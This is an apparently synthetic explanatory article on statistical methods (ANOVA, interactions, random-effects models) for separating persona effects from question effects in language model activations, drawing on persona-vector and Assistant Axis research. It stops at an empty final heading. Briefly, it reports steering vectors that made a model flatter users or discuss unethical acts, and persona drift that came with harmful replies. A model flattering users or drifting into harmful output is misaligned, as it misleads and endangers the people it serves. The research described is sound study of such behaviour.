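# Separating prompt effects from persona effects in language model activations

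## Persona activations as a table of personas and questions

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers usually train it to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can also play other characters, or *personas*, such as a ghost, a consultant or a con artist, if asked. As the model produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which vary with both the persona and the user's question. Measuring a persona's effect on the activations therefore requires separating it from the effect of the question's subject.

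The persona usually comes from a *system prompt*, a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, and the user's question comes after it. The model receives both as one stretch of text, and people call both prompts, so "prompt effect" can mean the effect of the character or of the question. For instance, *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compares "prompts" by how strongly they bring back a behavior that training had suppressed, and these are system prompts placed before a fixed set of questions. It is safer to use "question" for what the user puts to the model, even when it is really a task, and "persona" for the character, however the system prompt words it.

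### Activations and how researchers read them

A model first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of *layers*, each of which takes input from the vector and adds its output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. In persona research, an activation is usually the value of this sum at one layer and one token position. An activation can have anywhere from a few hundred numbers in small models to tens of thousands in some large ones. The Qwen3 model in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has 4,096 after each of its 94 layers, or about 385,000 numbers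 for a single token.

Nobody can interpret such a list by eye. The working assumption is that meaningful properties correspond to *directions* in the space of activations. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as minds, describes the geometry. A perpendicular from the activation to the direction meets it at a point, and the position of that point indicates how strongly the property is present. This position is the *projection* of the activation on the direction.

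Papers on this topic repeatedly use cosine similarity and principal component analysis. The *cosine similarity* of vectors a and b is a·b / (|a||b|). It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. *Principal component analysis* finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. If a few of these directions, called components, capture most of the variance, each vector's coordinates along them describe it fairly well.

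A response contains many tokens, so the researcher has to choose where to read the activations. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, compute three versions: the average over the input tokens, the average over the response tokens, and the last input token alone. At the last input token, the model has processed the system prompt and the question but has written nothing, so repeating the same input gives practically the same activation. An average over the response depends on the words the model produces, which vary between samples and change a good deal with the persona. Averaging over response tokens, also known as *pooling*, is still the common choice.

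### Two pipelines for persona data

The simpler of the two main methods produces a *persona vector*, a direction in activation space for a single character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced it in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), using two small open models. The researcher names and describes a trait, such as "evil", and an automated pipeline writes instructions that promote the trait and instructions that promote its opposite. The pipeline then takes the difference in activations between responses that show the trait and responses that do not. To check the vectors, the team added them to the model's activations as it wrote, a technique called *steering*. The "evil" vector made the model talk about unethical acts, and the "sycophancy" vector made it flatter the user.

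Wu and Henriksson followed this pipeline for seven traits, and their account sets out the steps. Each trait has five system prompts in its favor and five for its opposite. One of the instructions for "impolite" begins "Be direct and blunt without concern for social niceties". The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of instruction. A second language model, the *judge*, scores the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep those that reach 50 both for showing the intended trait and for coherence. They average each response over its tokens, and at every layer they compute

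persona vector = mean activation of the retained trait-promoting responses − mean activation of the retained trait-suppressing responses.

Other groups vary the last step. *Neural Transparency* (2025) ran every combination of system prompt and question, 400 responses in all, and separately averaged the responses that a judge kept on each side. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which looked for an altruism direction, subtracted within matched pairs that shared a question and then averaged the differences. The two calculations give the same vector if every response is kept. If the judge removes responses from only one side, the two separate averages cover different mixes of questions.

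Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, set out to map many personas and locate the model's default character among them. They used three larger open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, including *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and five system prompts for each, with another language model's help. They also prepared 240 questions meant to draw different answers from different characters, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each model answered every question under each of a role's five system prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. To capture the default Assistant, they asked the same questions under four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt, again giving 1,200 responses.

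A judge then sorted the role responses into three groups: those in which the model played the role fully, those in which it showed some attributes of the role but still identified itself as an AI, and those in which it did not take on the role. Lu and colleagues discarded the third group and treated the other two separately, keeping a role in a group only if it had at least ten responses there. One role could therefore yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", and the total number of vectors ranged from 377 to 463 depending on the model. Each *role vector* is the average activation over all response tokens and all retained responses, mostly at the middle layer. Before the principal component analysis, the researchers centered the role vectors by subtracting their mean from each one.

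Relatively few components account for most of the variance among the role vectors. Four components account for 70 percent of it in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The leading component tracks closeness to the default Assistant, with evaluators, reviewers and consultants toward one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans toward the other. This ordering is similar across the models, with a correlation above 0.92 between every pair. When Lu and colleagues projected the default Assistant onto the leading component, it fell within 3 percent of the end of the roles' range. On the next nine components, it fell well inside the range.

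They then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the mean default activation minus the mean of the fully role-playing vectors, which doesn't involve principal components. The axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading principal component at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the difference of means for replications because the leading component may not have the same meaning in another model.

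The 70 percent is a share of the variance among role vectors, each of which is an average over many responses. In single responses to ordinary chat messages, the persona components account for only a fifth to a third of the activation variance.

Later studies have reused the method at smaller scale. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built a deception axis from eight deceptive personas, seven honest ones and a default assistant, with two instructions per persona and ten questions. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an Assistant Axis in each of 31 languages from 30 roles and 50 questions sampled at random from the original lists. Their English axis for Qwen has a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, and their two independent English runs agree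 at 0.969, so the axis hardly depends on which 50 questions are used. Because the axis averages over roles as well as questions, this agreement doesn't show that a single role behaves steadily from one question to the next.

### The table behind the averages

Before any averaging, both pipelines produce the same kind of data. Put the personas in rows and the questions in columns, and enter in each *cell* the activation for that persona answering that question. Because every persona answers every question, statisticians call this a *crossed design*. (If each role had its own private list of questions, no comparison between roles could hold the question fixed.) With m personas and n questions the table looks like this:

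| Persona | Question 1 | Question 2 | … | Question n | Average over questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | x₁₁ | x₁₂ | … | x₁ₙ | v₁ |
| Bard | x₂₁ | x₂₂ | … | x₂ₙ | v₂ |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| Ghost | xₘ₁ | xₘ₂ | … | xₘₙ | vₘ |
| **Average over personas** | u₁ | u₂ | … | uₙ | grand mean |

Each entry is a vector of several thousand numbers. In *The Assistant Axis*, m is 275 and n is 240, so the full table for one model has 66,000 entries, with five responses for each before the judge removes any. Each of the five responses uses a different wording of the role, so the variation among them combines the effect of wording with the randomness of sampling.

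The role vector is the entry in the right-hand column, vᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ, except that it leaves out the responses the judge removed. Principal component analysis runs only on that column, not on the individual cells or the averages along the bottom row, which describe how each question shifts the activations regardless of who answers. The persona vector pipeline also has a table, but with only two rows, one for the trait and one for its opposite, and the persona vector is the difference between their entries in the right-hand column. When each trait has its own questions, the tables for two traits share no columns, so they can't be joined into a larger crossed table.

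A still larger table lies behind Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, who paired about 2,000 personas with 40 questions in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded one activation hᵢⱼ for each pair, at the last token of the response. From it they subtracted h₀ⱼ, the activation for the same question without any persona, and then they averaged over the questions:

xᵢ = (1/40) Σⱼ (hᵢⱼ − h₀ⱼ).

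Some 80,000 cells per model shrink in this way to about 2,000 vectors, one for each persona.

Kwon and colleagues average their similarity scores over questions because the activation also reflects the question's content, and averaging reduces this question-specific variation. If all personas answer the same questions, whatever a question contributes equally to every persona cancels out when one role vector is subtracted from another. Averaging is sensible for a researcher who needs a single vector per persona.

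Suppose the analyst's activation on question 1 differs from the ghost's activation on question 2. The two questions may be about different things, which alone would change the activations. The ghost may differ from the analyst in the same way on every question. Or question 2 may bring out something in the ghost that other questions do not. Comparing the two personas on the same question rules out the first explanation but cannot distinguish between the other two. That requires several questions and a look at the individual cells of the table before averaging them.

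Suppose that, on some direction, the ghost lies 2 units below the analyst when the question is about office etiquette and 6 units below when it is about death. The average difference is 4 units, which matches neither question. The average would be the same if the ghost were 4 units below on both questions. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, considers four prompts (a baseline, the persona alone, the task alone, and both together) and defines the interaction as the combined shift minus the two separate shifts.

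The same problem arises outside role-play. Lu and colleagues also ran long conversations between simulated users and a model with no system prompt. A numerical summary of each user message's meaning accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis. Requests for practical help kept replies near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away. Lu and colleagues interpret this movement as drift in the persona, and the harmful replies that sometimes accompanied it give that interpretation some support. But a reply about grief may also sit lower on the axis than a reply about code, whichever character is speaking. These conversations can't distinguish between the two explanations because they fill only one row of the table, the default Assistant's.

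## Main effects, interaction and noise

A table with several personas and several questions allows a researcher to split every activation into a sum of five parts:

hᵢⱼᵣ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ.

The subscript i stands for the persona, j for the question and r for the *replicate*, one of several repeated observations of the same cell. The grand mean μ is the average of all activations. The *main effect* of persona i, written αᵢ, is that persona's average minus μ, and the main effect of question j, written βⱼ, is that question's average minus μ. The *interaction* γᵢⱼ is what remains of the cell's average after subtracting μ, αᵢ and βⱼ. The *noise* eᵢⱼᵣ is a single observation minus its cell's average. The mean, effects, interaction and noise are all vectors with as many coordinates as the activation.

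Statisticians call this a two-way *analysis of variance*, or ANOVA. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied a three-way version to the residual stream. In their prompts, a conference runs between two months, and the model has to name the month that is the same distance from a third month. For January, March and May, the answer is July. They ran all 1,728 combinations of three months and split the last token's activation into main effects and interactions. They stress that the split is an exact identity, not an approximation. A small γ would be evidence that a model adds its persona and its question together, but a successful split is not, because the split works on any complete table of numbers.

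Sum-to-zero constraints make the parts unique. The αᵢ sum to zero over personas, the βⱼ sum to zero over questions, and the γᵢⱼ sum to zero over each row and each column. The noise sums to zero within each cell. Without these constraints, one could add any vector to every αᵢ, subtract it from μ, and get the same activations.

The constraints also make squared lengths add up. With m personas, n questions and R replicates in every cell,

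Σᵢⱼᵣ |hᵢⱼᵣ − μ|² = nR Σᵢ |αᵢ|² + mR Σⱼ |βⱼ|² + R Σᵢⱼ |γᵢⱼ|² + Σᵢⱼᵣ |eᵢⱼᵣ|².

Expanding the square on the left gives the four terms on the right plus cross products such as αᵢ·γᵢⱼ. For one persona, αᵢ is the same in every column, so its cross products with the interaction sum to αᵢ·(Σⱼ γᵢⱼ), which is zero. The other cross products sum to zero in the same way. Each term on the right is a *sum of squares*, and dividing it by the left-hand side gives that source's share of the total. The argument requires a *balanced* table, with the same number of observations in every cell.

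### A worked table

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, each cell has one observation, and there is no noise.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Persona average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Persona B | (1, 2) | (5, 6) | (3, 4) |
| **Question average** | (1, 1) | (5, 3) | (3, 2) |

The grand mean is (3, 2). Subtracting it from the persona averages gives main effects of (0, −2) for A and (0, 2) for B. The question effects are (−2, −1) and (2, 1). If persona and question effects only added, persona B's activation on question 2 would be (3, 2) + (0, 2) + (2, 1) = (5, 5). The actual activation is (5, 6), so the interaction in that cell is (0, 1). The same calculation gives an interaction of (0, 1) for A on question 1 and (0, −1) in the other two cells.

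| Source | Squared length in each cell | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 4 | 16 | 40% |
| Question | 5 | 20 | 50% |
| Interaction | 1 | 4 | 10% |
| **Total** | | **40** | **100%** |

A direct calculation gives the same total: the squared distances of the four cells from the grand mean are 8, 8, 4 and 20, which sum to 40. The cross products cancel only when summed over the whole table. For persona B, the product of the persona effect and the interaction is −2 on question 1 and +2 on question 2.

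A two-by-two table cannot show which cell is exceptional, because its four interaction residuals can differ only in sign. Here they all have length 1, so the interaction cannot be assigned to persona B's activation on question 2, even though that activation looks like the odd one out. Rosnow and Rosenthal (1995), in *Some Things You Learn Aren't So*, complain that many researchers interpret interactions while ignoring the residuals that define them.

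Variation within a persona can come from prompt effects that all personas share, as well as from interaction. In the worked table, 24 of the 40 units, or 60 percent, lie within personas, but 20 of those come from a shift that both personas share. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) makes this distinction for behavior, separating people's shared response to a situation from the response specific to one person. It cites a study of Reddit text in which 72 to 74 percent of the variance in personality traits lay within persons. That study did not remove measurement noise, so its figure combines shared responses, person-specific responses and noise, and the interaction could be a small part of it.

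### Measuring from a baseline cell

The calculation so far uses *mean coding*, which measures every effect from an average. Xu's definition of the interaction, as the combined shift minus the two separate shifts, uses *baseline coding*, which measures every effect from one chosen cell. Take persona A on question 1 as the baseline:

- Changing only the persona shifts the activation by (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2).
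- Changing only the question shifts it by (5, 0) − (1, 0) = (4, 0).
- Changing both shifts it by (5, 6) − (1, 0) = (4, 6).

The interaction is (4, 6) − (0, 2) − (4, 0) = (0, 4). Its length is 4, and the length of the combined shift is √52, about 7.2. Xu reports the ratio of these lengths. Here the ratio is 0.55, although the interaction accounts for only 10 percent of the sum of squares.

Part of the gap arises because one figure is a ratio of lengths and the other a ratio of squared lengths, and 0.55 squared is 0.31. The baseline-coded interaction is also a larger vector. It equals γ for B on question 2, minus γ for B on question 1, minus γ for A on question 2, plus γ for A on question 1. In a two-by-two table, these four terms all point the same way once their signs are applied, so their sum is four times as long as any one of them. The denominators also differ. One is the distance between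 two opposite cells, and the other is the spread of all the cells around their mean.

The ratio of 0.55 therefore gives the size of the error a researcher would make by adding the persona's shift on question 1 to the question's shift with persona A to predict B on question 2. Researchers need this ratio to tell whether a shift measured with one question or persona carries over to another. The 10 percent is the share of variation in the whole table that remains after each persona and each question has received one average shift, so it is the better guide to how much a table of averages leaves out.

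The ratio also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is persona A on question 2, the combined shift to persona B on question 1 is (−4, 2), with a length of about 4.5. The interaction still has length 4, so the ratio rises to 0.89, while the share stays at 10 percent. The persona effect also depends on how it is defined. Measured from the original baseline, it is B's difference from A on question 1 alone, which is (0, 2), whereas the average difference over both questions is (0, 4).

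Baseline coding makes sense when there is a natural default, such as a model with no persona. But in a large table, every interaction is calculated from the same baseline activation, so anything odd about that activation affects all of them. The two codings always agree on whether a table is perfectly additive, because the interactions are all zero under one coding exactly when they are all zero under the other.

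### Noise and unequal cells

With one observation per cell, the data contain only the sum of γᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼᵣ, so no calculation can separate them. Replicates make it possible to do so. Suppose each cell of the worked table has two observations, one (0, 1) above the cell's average and the other (0, 1) below it. The sums of squares for persona, question and interaction double to 32, 40 and 8, and the noise adds another 8. Some of the noise also gets into the cell averages. The spread within cells implies a noise variance of 2 per observation, which would produce an average interaction sum of squares of 2 even if the two-by-two table were additive. About a quarter of the apparent interaction is therefore expected from noise alone. Variance component estimation makes this correction for every source.

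Baseline coding is more sensitive to noise because its interaction term combines four separate activations. In an additive table with one observation per cell, the term's expected squared length is therefore four times the noise variance. Xu avoided sampling noise by always taking the models' most probable next token.

The noise term captures whatever varies between replicates. Repeated runs of the same prompt barely differ at the last input token, so the noise there is close to zero. But γ then includes any effect specific to the one wording chosen for that persona and question. A researcher who wants a result that holds across wordings needs paraphrases as replicates.

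Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, separated interaction from noise in model outputs. They crossed 230 facts with up to six ways of asking for them, such as an open question or a true-or-false statement, and wrote ten paraphrases for each combination. Their outcome was the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing. In the final version of the OLMo 3 7B model, the fact accounted for 35 percent of the variance, the task for 3 percent, the interaction for 23 percent and the paraphrases for 39 percent. With only one paraphrase per combination, the interaction and the paraphrase effects would have been combined in a single remainder of more than half the variance. Much of that remainder would have come from wording, not from differences in how easily the model retrieves a fact in different tasks.

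Unequal cell sizes cause a different confusion, in which a question effect looks like a persona effect. The first coordinate of the worked table is 1 on question 1 and 5 on question 2 for both personas, so it has no persona effect and no interaction. Suppose a judge has filtered the responses, leaving persona A with three answers to question 1 and one to question 2, and persona B with the reverse. A's average is now 2 and B's is 4, but only because they answered different mixes of questions.

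The shares also stop being well defined, because they depend on which factor the researcher fits first. The total sum of squares in this example is 32. If the persona averages are fitted first, persona accounts for 8, or 25 percent. If the question averages are fitted first, question accounts for all 32 and persona for none. The 8 units that change assignment reflect the correlation between persona and question in the sample, and the interaction is zero in both calculations. Filtering by a judge can easily produce such a correlation, since some characters are harder for a model to maintain on some questions.

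### Interactions that depend on the measuring scale

Researchers often reduce an activation or an answer to a single number, a *scalar readout*. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the log odds of a model's answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of answer A to the probability of answer B. They measured a persona effect as the change in log odds when one attribute of the persona changes, and allowed that effect to differ between questions. The choice of scale affects whether there is an interaction, and log odds are one of several options.

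Suppose the readout is how likely the model is to refuse. Persona A has log odds of −3 on question 1 and 0 on question 2, and persona B has −1 and 2. B is 2 units higher on both questions, so there is no interaction on the log odds scale. As probabilities, these are about 5 and 50 percent for A and 27 and 88 percent for B. Switching from A to B adds 22 percentage points on question 1 and 38 on question 2, so there is an interaction on the probability scale. An interaction is called *removable* if some increasing transformation of the scale eliminates it, as converting to log odds does here.

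Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, brought the problem to memory researchers' attention. He imagined an experiment in which recall falls faster in one condition than in another, and drew four increasing curves that might connect the quality of a memory with the probability of recall. The recall data are consistent with all four curves, but memory quality also falls faster in the first condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under a third, and more slowly in the first condition under the fourth.

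The same ambiguity occurs in real data. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study in which smoking alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos alone by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1, relative to people exposed to neither. Adding the separate excess risks predicts 30.9, and multiplying the separate risks predicts 221.3. The observed combined risk is higher than the additive prediction, though not significantly, and much lower than the multiplicative one. They argue that a scale should above all be interpretable, and that it is a mistake to remove an interaction by adopting a scale nobody understands.

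In a *crossover interaction*, the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. No increasing transformation can remove this interaction, because increasing transformations preserve order. The same review describes a type of hormone therapy associated with a higher risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight (1.54 times that of women who had never used it) and a lower risk in obese women (0.67 times). A persona that makes refusal more likely on one question and less likely on another would be another example.

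Crossovers can be easy to miss. Suppose persona A scores 1 and 2 on two questions and persona B scores 4 and 3. B is higher on both, so the lines do not cross in a plot with one line per persona. But they do cross in a plot with one line per question, because A scores higher on question 2 than on question 1 and B scores lower. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues therefore check both plots in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (2011). They went through 66 significant two-by-two interactions from one year of a psychology journal and classified only four as crossovers.

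They also describe a borderline type, in which the lines touch but do not cross. In the second coordinate of the worked table, for example, persona A scores 0 on both questions, and persona B scores 2 and 6. Any strictly increasing transformation keeps A's scores equal and B's scores unequal, so it cannot make the table additive. But if A had scored 0 and 0.1, some increasing transformation would make that small step as large as the step from 2 to 6. The classification depends on an exact tie, which noisy data cannot establish.

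Larger tables can rule out additivity without any crossover. Loftus gives a hypothetical example, whose rows and columns could be personas and questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Persona 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Persona 3 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The personas have the same order on every question, and the questions have the same order for every persona, but no order-preserving scale makes every cell the sum of a persona part p and a question part q. On such a scale, p₁ + q₂ would exceed p₂ + q₃ because 0.70 exceeds 0.65, and p₂ + q₁ would exceed p₃ + q₂ because 0.45 exceeds 0.35. Adding the inequalities and canceling p₂ and q₂ leaves p₁ + q₁ greater than p₃ + q₃. But persona 1 scores 0.50 on question 1, which is less than the 0.55 persona 3 scores on question 3. Measurement theorists call this test *double cancellation*.

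Only part of this problem applies to activations. Projecting them onto a direction is a linear operation, so the interaction in the projection is the projection of γ, and an additive table of activations gives additive projections. Converting log odds to probabilities and scaling every activation to the same length are nonlinear, and either step can produce an interaction in the outputs even when the activations are additive. An interaction in the outputs is therefore weak evidence of one in the activations, unless it is a crossover and the output is an increasing function of a single projection. The size of an output interaction also depends on the scale. When Elhelo and colleagues left out the adjustment for guessing, the interaction's share rose from 23 to 41 percent.

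### Shares in thousands of dimensions

The sum of squares for a vector is the sum over its coordinates, so coordinates with large variance count for more. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) describes a few outlier dimensions in language models with variances orders of magnitude larger than the rest. An article in Transformer Circuits Thread reports that in one model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer are outliers. A raw share of the sum of squares can therefore reflect how a handful of coordinates respond to persona and question.

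Not every large coordinate does this. Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a very small number of activation values up to 100,000 times larger than others, but these stay largely constant whatever the input, so subtracting the grand mean largely removes them. Failing to subtract the mean can be seriously misleading. Without centering, the squared lengths in the worked table add up to 92, of which the grand mean supplies 52, and the interaction's share drops from 10 to about 4 percent. Leaving the mean in can also distort similarity scores. Zhou and colleagues compared how strongly models scale different persona effects under different prompt wordings, again using outputs. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.99 before they removed the shared mean and 0.15 to 0.63 afterwards.

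One remedy for outlier coordinates is *whitening*, which stretches and rotates the space until the total variance is the same in every direction. The interaction's whitened share is the trace of T⁻¹G divided by d, where T is the matrix of total sums of squares and cross products, G is the corresponding matrix for the interaction, and d is the number of dimensions. Another option is to split the variance along a single direction of interest. The table below shows these measures for the worked example before and after multiplying the first coordinate by 10 to imitate an outlier.

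| Measure | Persona | Question | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share, original table | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Raw share, first coordinate × 10 | 1.0% | 98.8% | 0.2% |
| Whitened share, either version | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Second coordinate alone, either version | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The whitened figures match the original raw ones by coincidence. Stretching the coordinate doesn't change the whitened figures, but it reduces the raw interaction share to a fortieth of its former value, even though persona and question combine as before. If the model's behavior depends only on the second coordinate, the relevant numbers are in the last row.

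Whitening gives every coordinate the same weight, even a nearly constant one whose small variations may be mostly noise. It also makes the interaction share uninformative in small designs. When an activation has at least as many coordinates as the table has cells, the whitened interaction share for m personas and n tasks generally equals (m − 1)(n − 1)/(mn − 1), whatever the data are. For the eight personas and six tasks in Xu's larger grid, that is 74 percent. A table with 66,000 cells, like that of Lu and colleagues, avoids this problem.

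When activations have more coordinates than the design has cells, there is generally some direction along which the interaction accounts for all of the variance, so finding one by searching means little. Researchers should instead choose the direction using other data or for its known effect on behavior.

When the direction does come from elsewhere, a tiny raw share can matter. Suppose 4,096 coordinates vary equally and one of them controls whether the model refuses. If the interaction accounts for all the variation in that coordinate and none in the others, its raw share is 0.02 percent, but it determines every difference in refusal.

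Removing an interaction from the activations tests whether its length reflects its influence on the model's output. Arora and colleagues subtracted one interaction at a time from the last token's activation at a given layer and let the model continue. All three pairwise interactions between months had a clear geometric order, but their influence differed. Around layers 15 to 17 of Llama 3.1 8B, removing the interaction between the first two months sharply reduced accuracy, while removing either of the others had little effect. The influential interaction was also the longest of the three. For personas and tasks, however, Xu found that an interaction's length did not predict how much the model's next words would change without it.

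Arora and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping only the grand mean and a single interaction. From about layer 18, the model answered more accurately with just the grand mean and the three-way interaction than with its activations intact.

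## Crossed random-effects models for activations

Sums of squares describe only the personas and questions in a table, but researchers usually want to know about others as well. For example, they may want to know whether a persona vector built from 240 questions would look much the same with 240 new ones, or how much a typical persona's effect varies from one question to the next. A *random-effects model* treats the table's rows and columns as samples from larger populations and estimates how much variance each source contributes in those populations. When the design is crossed, the model is called a crossed random-effects model.

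### Fixed and random factors

A factor is *fixed* if its levels in the study are the only ones of interest, and *random* if they represent a larger set. Persona is fixed for someone who studies one contrast, such as "evil" against its opposite, and random for someone who maps the characters a model can play. Question is nearly always random. For example, a finding about the oracle or gamer persona matters because it should hold for questions beyond the 240 in *The Assistant Axis*. One exception is a safety test whose items never change, where question is fixed.

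Whether the questions are treated as fixed or as a random sample affects the standard error of the difference between personas. Suppose two personas each answer 20 questions ten times, and along some direction the interaction has a variance of 20 and the noise a variance of 25. If only these 20 questions matter, noise is the only source of error in the difference between the two persona averages, and the standard error is √(2 × 25/200) = 0.5. If the questions are a sample, the interaction adds error too, and the standard error is √(2 × (20/20 + 25/200)) = 1.5. Collecting more responses to the same questions can bring the first standard error close to zero, but it can't bring the second below 1.4.

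Psychologists of language met this problem early. Their experiments sampled both people and words, but their statistics treated only the people as a sample. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized this practice as the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. On Stanford University's *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration* page, he describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, describe his remedy, a test statistic that in its simplest form combines one analysis across people with another across words. Either analysis alone can produce far too many false positives. In extreme cases simulated by Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, the rate was at least ten times the intended one.

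Baayen and colleagues argue that most language materials have to be treated as a sample, because nobody could list all possible sentences. The same holds for questions to a language model, but a sample of questions may not be representative. Lu and colleagues wrote their questions to draw different answers from different characters, so variance components estimated from their table would describe questions of that kind. The persona and interaction variances could both be smaller for everyday requests.

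Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same neglect in experiments that use photographs or other stimuli to represent a social category. They proposed *mixed models*, which contain both fixed and random factors, and treated participants and stimuli as random. For persona research, the fixed factor might be a trait and its opposite, and the random factor the questions. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), warns that the meaning of the variance between participants depends on how the conditions are coded. If the two conditions are coded +1 and −1, this variance refers to participants' averages over both conditions. If they are coded 1 and 0, it refers only to the condition coded 0. Mean coding and baseline coding of personas differ in the same way.

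Brain imaging is a close parallel to activation research, since a scan also yields many numbers for each stimulus. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reviewed 100 randomly chosen experiments and judged that 63 should have treated their stimuli as a sample. When the researchers reanalyzed several datasets with random stimulus effects, they found that most of the original test statistics were 50 to 200 percent too large. In their simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, the corrected effects were 17 percent smaller on average for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and 67 percent smaller for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Adding participants to a small set of stimuli therefore makes the overstatement worse. A study that compared emotional with practical questions would run the same risk if it used 2,000 personas but only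 a handful of questions of each type.

### Estimating the variance components

Specialists in educational testing arrived at a similar model by asking how far they could trust a test score. In the early 1960s, Cronbach and his colleagues reinterpreted reliability as how well one observation generalizes to a "universe" of observations that would have served equally well. In a later paper with Rajaratnam and Gleser, he called a person's average over that universe the *universe score*. The resulting *generalizability theory* took its standard form in a 1972 monograph, which grew mainly out of work from the 1960s (Brennan and Liao, 2020, *Generalizability Theory References*). For activations, the persona takes the place of the test taker, and its universe score is its average activation over every question the researcher would accept.

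The model has the same five parts as before, hᵢⱼᵣ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ, but each persona effect αᵢ is now a random draw from a population with mean zero. The terms βⱼ, γᵢⱼ and eᵢⱼᵣ are also random draws, each from its own population with mean zero. A persona's interactions γᵢⱼ average to zero over all possible questions, but generally not over the n questions in the study.

αᵢ is a vector with d coordinates, so a d × d *covariance matrix* describes its variability. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. The *trace*, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the expected squared length of αᵢ. We write σ²(persona) for this trace, and σ²(question), σ²(interaction) and σ²(noise) for the traces for the question, interaction and noise terms.

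A *mean square* is a sum of squares divided by its *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent differences that went into it. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, tabulate the expected mean squares for persons and test items. Adding the equations up over coordinates gives the version for activations, with m personas, n questions and R replicates:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Expected mean square |
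|---|---|---|
| Persona | m − 1 | σ²(noise) + R σ²(interaction) + nR σ²(persona) |
| Question | n − 1 | σ²(noise) + R σ²(interaction) + mR σ²(question) |
| Interaction | (m − 1)(n − 1) | σ²(noise) + R σ²(interaction) |
| Noise | mn(R − 1) | σ²(noise) |

The first row follows from what goes into a persona's average. Over n questions with R replicates each, that average contains the persona effect, the mean of n interactions and the mean of nR noise terms. Its variance is therefore σ²(persona) + σ²(interaction)/n + σ²(noise)/(nR), and the mean square is nR times as large. Solving from the bottom of the table upward, with MS for the observed mean square, gives

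- σ²(noise) = MS(noise)
- σ²(interaction) = [MS(interaction) − MS(noise)] / R
- σ²(question) = [MS(question) − MS(interaction)] / (mR)
- σ²(persona) = [MS(persona) − MS(interaction)] / (nR)

The two-by-two table in the previous section, with two observations per cell, had sums of squares of 32 for persona, 40 for question, 8 for interaction and 8 for noise. The degrees of freedom are 1, 1, 1 and 4, so the mean squares are 32, 40, 8 and 2. The estimated components are 6 for persona, 8 for question, 3 for interaction and 2 for noise. The interaction's share is now 3/19, or 16 percent, compared with 9 percent of the sum of squares, because the formulas take out the interaction and noise that had leaked into the persona and question averages. (Two personas and two questions are far too few for a real estimate. The example only shows the arithmetic.)

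Without replicates, interaction and noise stay combined, but the formulas for persona and question still work because they don't use MS(noise). Hardy and Kim (2026) accept this limit in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, which analyzes how 16 language models misjudge school lessons. They divide the error by lesson, rubric item, model and prompt, and leave the four-way interaction combined with noise.

### Negative estimates and missing cells

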